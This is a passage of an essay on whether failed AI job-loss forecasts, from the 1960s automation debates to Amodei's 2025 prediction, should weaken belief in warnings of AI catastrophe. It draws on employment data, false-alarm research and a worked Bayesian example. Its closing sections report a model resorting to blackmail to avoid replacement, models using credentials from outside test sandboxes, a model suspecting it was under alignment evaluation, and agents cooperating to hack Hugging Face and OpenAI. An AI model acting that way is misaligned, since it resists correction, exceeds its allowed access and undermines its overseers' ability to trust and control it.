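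In Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution*, a newsletter writer who worries that AI will concentrate power calls the Triple Revolution memorandum a cautionary tale about forecasting, though he gets the memorandum's name wrong. He says there was "no urgent job displacement" in the 1960s. That goes too far, since the Commission found large-scale displacement, but lasting mass unemployment never came. He mainly wants to remind himself that academics can obsess over the wrong problem, and then admits that AI coding agents make this time feel different. One of his readers replied that making policy on speculation is "almost always a losing bet". The 1960s can't support such a broad rule, which would forbid preparing for any danger that hasn't happened yet.

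Others are more confident. Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites* quotes the financier Steven Rattner, who recalled that *Life* magazine warned in about 1963 that automation would make jobs scarce, and that "employment boomed" afterwards. Rattner applied this lesson only to the economy. ITIF concludes from past failed alarms that labour markets "have always adapted", but it ends its history with a 1964 statement by the Council of Economic Advisers that covers more than labour markets. The Council rejected both the "apprehension that the machine will become our master" and the fear that Americans couldn't adjust to rapid change, calling this outlook "defeatist". The Council may have meant the phrase about the machine only as a flourish, but its ample evidence about adjustment doesn't bear on who controls the machines.

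Norbert Wiener was an early target. Around 1966 the libertarian journal *Left and Right* mocked his 1949 prediction of "a decade or more of ruin and despair", by then at least 17 years late, and the "doom criers" who kept repeating it. The journal also claimed that many witnesses had told Congress the same thing in the mid-1950s, but few of the witnesses in 1955 expected mass layoffs. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) make a smaller error in the other direction by citing the Commission to show that "automation anxiety is nothing new", although the Commission spent much of its report arguing that the anxiety was exaggerated.

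Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by the Cato Institute in November, draws the broadest lesson, arguing that technology makes lives better and that history should therefore reassure people who fear AI. It is hard to dispute that technology has improved lives on average over two centuries. But nuclear weapons are technology too, and the benefits of household appliances don't help in judging their dangers. A history of past alarms also can't include a case of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

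In *Ok Computer*, Avent, who covered these debates for *The Economist*, describes coming to think that the standard reply, that people have worried for centuries and have always been wrong, was misleading in many respects. *The American Interest* draws a more modest lesson from the 1960s, that forecasters extrapolate from anecdotes and overestimate the speed of change. That lesson also applies to warnings of catastrophe, where it is a reason to distrust anyone's dates but not to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

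### What Herbert Simon predicted

Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast about machines is often cited as an example of early overconfidence. He made it in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", written for the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school, so the twenty years ended in 1980. The American Interest misdates it to 1956, perhaps through confusion with a 1957 talk, described by Conversable Economist (2020), in which Simon and Allen Newell looked about ten years ahead. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives 1965, probably from *The Shape of Automation*, the book in which Simon reprinted the essay.

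Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original for the Open Philanthropy Project and quotes the whole passage. Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence he said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) reproduces Simon's example. Suppose a computer is 1,000 times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. The firm gets more from the computer by using it for bookkeeping, so it hires fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

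This only works while computer time is scarce. If the firm could run as many machines as it liked for almost nothing, it would use them for dictation too. People might still find work, but it might not pay enough to live on.

Simon was badly wrong about the technology. He thought it would be surprising if computers didn't match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He was much closer on employment, and Langlois thinks the essay's account of how people and machines would divide the work has held up remarkably well. People now quote Simon as an example of AI hype, but he was also one of the leading critics of the alarm about jobs. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, he attacked the writers who wanted automation "toward the top of the agenda". His mistakes about technology were therefore a poor guide to whether he was right about employment.

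### When AI researchers lost faith in their own dates

Some missed forecasts of the period did damage the credibility of later ones, but they were about what machines would be able to do rather than about jobs. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosive development in science, driven by machines designing better machines, would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of the early optimism.

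The change was already visible in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists. About 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* cites this as a sign that researchers' extreme optimism, if it was ever typical, didn't last long. Armstrong and Sotala's review of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive supports such caution. They found that the experts contradicted one another and that their dates looked no different from those of amateurs or from predictions that had already failed.

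The best historical evidence that missed forecasts discredit later ones is that researchers became sceptical of predicted dates for human-level AI after earlier dates had passed. That reaction was sensible, but a missed forecast about jobs is a much weaker reason to doubt warnings of catastrophe.

### Which forecasts have come due

| Forecast | Window | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work | By 1980 | Missed |
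| Leontief, 1983: many people lose their work | 30 to 40 years | Missed |
| Yang, 2018: a million truck drivers out of work | A few years | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI that codes like a mid-level engineer | Probably 2025 | Due, but too vague to score |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
| Sanders and other Senate Democrats, October 2025: nearly 100 million American jobs lost | October 2035 | Open |
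| McCrory, July 2026: AI does not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Open |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented a remark about AI's capabilities by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as a forecast that mid-level coders might be unnecessary within the year. By the article's own account, he had said only that AI would eventually reduce the need for them. A reader who remembered the Axios version would fault him for a prediction he hadn't made.

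Amodei's forecast comes from the same article. He said that AI "could" do this within one to five years, so even full employment in 2030 wouldn't refute him, but most people will treat his statement as a prediction. The article also described a test in which Anthropic's newest model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Readers therefore saw his job forecast alongside evidence of dangerous conduct, which makes it easy to judge one by the other.

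Amodei's account has shifted since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" after all. These changes may reflect honest uncertainty, but they will make it hard to say in 2030 what he got wrong.

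The Senate Democrats' forecast relied on an analysis by ChatGPT, according to *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (Pethokoukis, 2025). That's a reason to doubt the number now, but the deadline is almost nine years away, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

### What employment data show so far

The earliest date Amodei gave has passed, and unemployment is nowhere near the level he described. The American rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026. Reaching 10 percent would take nearly 10 million more unemployed people in a labour force of about 170 million. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen, relative to other workers, among those whose tasks people often automate with the company's Claude models. Lichtenberg notes that this is hard to reconcile with AI already replacing workers on a large scale.

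The evidence is different for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

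Statistics Canada was more doubtful, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). It found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must explain at least that part of the decline. The three countries may also differ.

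McCrory's result and the Stanford one are compatible. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't appear in the unemployment rate for any occupation. McCrory himself says hiring has softened for young people in jobs exposed to AI.

In July, Leamer (2026) prematurely declared the matter settled in *The ‘AI kills jobs’ myth is collapsing*. The evidence so far counts against a sudden collapse in employment in 2025 or 2026 but is less informative about 2030, and none of these studies rules out growing harm to people at the start of their careers.

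### What false alarms do to trust

Some of the best data on false alarms come from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, apparently because people had learned to ignore the warnings.

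Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *"Cry Wolf" Effect?* (2019), found no such pattern in surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether residents said they would protect themselves. Residents didn't know the actual rate either. They generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and people can't hold errors they haven't noticed against forecasters. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, so I would not dismiss the effect, but it doesn't seem to be universal.

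Experiments suggest that people's response to warnings depends on how often they expect them to be genuine and on whether they are given a probability. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten people answered alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be genuine. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly fewer false alarms made little difference, but participants made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. A forecaster who says there is a 20 percent chance of mass unemployment has less to explain if it doesn't happen. Amodei gave ranges for the date and the damage, but no probability.

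In all of this research, the false alarms and the next warning concern the same danger. The effect should be weaker when the false alarms were about jobs and the new warning is about catastrophe. But AI rules are much more burdensome than sheltering in a basement, and people who don't want that burden may welcome a reason to ignore the warning.

### How far belief should fall

Some loss of belief is reasonable, and a small calculation shows how much. All the numbers in it are invented.

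Suppose you think a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If it's reliable, you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, and if not, at 2 percent. Your overall estimate is therefore 11 percent. The source then forecasts mass job losses. A reliable source has a 30 percent chance of getting such a forecast wrong, and an unreliable one has an 80 percent chance.

The chance that the source is reliable and misses is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the chance that it is unreliable and misses is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Once the forecast misses, the probability that the source is reliable becomes 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27 percent. Your probability for the catastrophe becomes (0.27 × 20 percent) + (0.73 × 2 percent), or about 7 percent.

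So a miss should lower belief by more than a third in this example, but not come close to eliminating it. Anyone who accepts this also has to raise their belief if the forecast comes true, to 16 percent with the same numbers.

| Case | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| The job forecast misses | 11% | 6.9% |
| The job forecast comes true | 11% | 16% |
| It misses, but even a reliable source would miss with probability 0.6 | 11% | 9.7% |
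| It misses, but other evidence leaves belief at 12% if the source is reliable and 8% if not | 10% | 9.1% |

In the third case, a forecaster understands AI well but still gets jobs wrong. Employers have to buy a system, reorganize around it and decide to cut staff, and the Commission's studies found that new inventions took years to spread. A catastrophe depends more on what the most capable systems can do, and a few systems in a laboratory might be enough to cause one. But slow adoption excuses a missed job forecast only if the forecaster allowed for it in advance, since an unreliable forecaster can always blame it afterwards.

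McCrory's explanation complicates this division. He thinks AI hasn't replaced more workers because its abilities are "stubbornly jagged". No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and people still have to catch its mistakes. If he's right, the missing job losses are some evidence of what AI can and can't do.

I don't think missed job forecasts tell us much about dangerous capabilities. A system has to do nearly everything an accountant does to replace one, including the parts it's bad at, but it needs to be good at only one thing to break into a company's computers. A system with uneven abilities could therefore leave employment almost unchanged and still be very dangerous. McCrory also accepts that AI might begin to automate innovation, which would undermine his forecast, though he doesn't expect that soon.

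A missed forecast about AI capabilities is a stronger reason to doubt warnings of catastrophe than a missed forecast about jobs. If Amodei had predicted that AI agents would be able to work alone for a day by late 2026, and they had still been able to do so for only an hour, that would have been a good reason to doubt his other warnings.

### Measuring the systems directly

The evaluator METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete half the time, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

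AI performance on paid work has risen similarly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that month, the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Capability has risen very quickly, but employers still have good reasons to keep their staff, so a job forecast can be wrong even though the technology has not stalled.

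A system that can do harm won't necessarily try to, so researchers also test how the systems behave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This is encouraging, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

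Incidents outside the tests are harder to dismiss. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #87*, describes how OpenAI told long-lived agents to pursue a single goal relentlessly, and they cooperated to cheat, hacking Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Readers who distrust job forecasters can still learn something from this incident.

It also closely resembles the loss of control that Wiener warned about in 1960. His forecast of mass unemployment had clearly failed by 1966, but a reader who dismissed him for that would also have dismissed his warning about control, which was the better of the two.
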